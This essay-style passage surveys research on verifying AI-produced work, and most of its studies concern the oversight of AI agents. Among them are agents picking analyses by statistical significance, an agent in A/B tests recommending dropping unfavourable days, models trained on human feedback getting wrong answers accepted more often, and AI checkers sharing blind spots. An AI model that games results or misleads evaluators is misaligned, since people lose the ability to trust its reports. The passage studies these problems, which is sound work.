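The agents' own precautions were unreliable. Some adjusted their results for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't work because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data. In data on immigration and support for welfare, the subject on which the 73 research teams had disagreed, GPT-6-Luna took steps to limit its search but still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

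A checker can do something about this that would be impossible with a human analyst, which is to reset the agent and give it the same task again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. They define a multiplier:

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result is favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

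The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect. If an agent chooses its analysis based on the results, then by Bayes' rule the true chance is λ times the reported one. Here λ is the rate at which the agent chooses that analysis in favourable subsamples, divided by the rate in all subsamples. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and on reruns it chooses the same analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 30% of all subsamples. Then λ is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06, and the result is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%.

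The checker can apply the correction without understanding how the agent searches, so the correction could work on future models too. But the checker needs the data, the original instructions and the same version of the agent. A training provider that used an agent to evaluate its own course could give the agency all three. If it gave only the finding, the agency couldn't calculate λ.

The method also assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes people doing this in A/B tests, where a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen customers. It reports that in a number of sessions an agent recommended tricks such as removing days with unfavourable results. One experimenter asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. In a four-week test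 of a change that has no effect, checking each of the four separate weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and checking overlapping periods too raises that chance further.

Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches. On the other hand, an agent leaves a record of each request, which a conversation between colleagues usually doesn't. The experimenters now audit these records for attempts to search for significant results or to exclude data afterwards.

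### Convincing answers and shared mistakes

A model can also become harder to check without anybody asking for a particular result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge their answers. After training, the answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Researchers who later reviewed the code reported serious bugs in the training setup, and they didn't find the effect when they repeated one of the experiments with corrections. The effect is plausible because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, but its size under realistic conditions is uncertain.

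Using AI as the evaluator would remove the time limit. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI "manufactures false confidence" because the two systems share blind spots. They argue for this claim but offer no measurements.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people might also agree more often than that. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI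 judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves.

These results support the premise about shared mistakes, but shared mistakes create false confidence only if an agency treats the checkers' mistakes as independent. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second checker misses half of the flaws that got past the first, together they miss 10%. The second checker still halves the number of missed flaws, but an agency that assumed independence would expect only 4% to get through.

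The agency can measure the overlap by planting known flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs. But it can't plant a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, so both the test and the checks would miss harms in a shared blind spot. Two AI systems trained on much the same writing may well have such a blind spot. Checks based on other evidence, such as employment records from the districts around a course, would protect better than a second model.

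### Reviewers' time

If AI checkers aren't reliable enough to work alone, human attention limits how much anyone can check. The best evidence on this limit comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer proposes and a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

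The company neared its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more of the code than human reviews, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes. This is good evidence that the extra code didn't cause many more faults per change that developers notice quickly. It is weaker evidence about slow problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair in three years. The company had unusually favourable conditions, with no spending limits on AI tools, and developers chose when to adopt them, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain.

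Public code projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after an adjustment for who contributed the changes. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% before agents came into use to below 30%. Their changes were already reviewed less often than other people's, so AI explains at most part of the gap between them and other contributors.

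In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also said AI reviewers improved quality and speed, and helped them decide where to look. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

Journals face similar pressure. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over that period, so reviewers agreed to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more.

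*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites these figures and models how making research easier to produce can reduce the total knowledge that reviewers verify. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. Ambitious work takes weaker researchers more effort, so scope helps the editor identify the stronger ones. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science.

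The same thing could happen to the job-training agency. Suppose it looks more closely at any provider that submits a detailed evaluation plan, and this attention is worth $30,000 to the provider. The plan costs a good provider $20,000 and a bad one $50,000, so only good providers write one. AI then cuts these costs by 90%, to $2,000 and $5,000, so every provider submits a plan. The agency could keep bad providers out by requiring plans more than six times as long, but its staff would have to read the longer plans.

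Achim assumes that the time reviewers need to verify work grows without limit as the work gets broader. He proves that, beyond some point, making research easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge or the time reviewers volunteer, and may reduce them, even if the editor uses reviewers as well as possible. Reviewers' attention shifts towards weaker work, so they expect to achieve less and offer less time. Total welfare could still rise, because research is easier to produce.

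In the model, easier production never reduces verified knowledge or the time reviewers give if the editor can see quality directly. The decline therefore happens because quality is hidden, and a larger volume of work alone would not cause it. This makes preliminary screening an especially valuable job for AI. Achim finds that more informative screening increases both verified knowledge and the time reviewers give, as does technology that saves reviewers' time. Submission fees that depend on a paper's scope can also help. The results about volunteers don't apply to an agency that pays its evaluators, but the loss of an informative signal does.

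Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, is more doubtful that better AI can solve the problem. He argues that dishonest or careless authors can always use AI to produce plausible papers in bulk, whereas each complex claim has to be checked separately. But each paper also has to be written separately, so the argument holds only if checking remains more work than writing. Ma proposes that authors list their claims, evidence and assumptions, and record how these support one another. A reviewer, human or AI, could then check one link at a time.

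### From papers and code to outcomes

Most of this evidence concerns work that a checker can examine immediately. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of AI agents for concentrating on studies whose code and data are available, even though testing a claim again may require new data. An agent that reproduced the first-year results of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme would have confirmed that the children had made gains. The analysis contained no error, and the evidence against the programme didn't exist until the children were older.

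The results carry over better where a government already holds the relevant data and nobody has had time to examine them. Chicago had for years kept the answer sheets that revealed cheating when Jacob and Levitt analysed them. An agent could run a similar search across every district soon after each test. It could also compare a proposed payment with hundreds of benefit rules before the payment starts. Staff can use records to confirm what the agent finds in both cases.

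AI might also suggest harms that the existing measures miss, a task Christiano expects people to do too slowly. But the agency would still have to wait for evidence of some harms, such as other applicants losing jobs.
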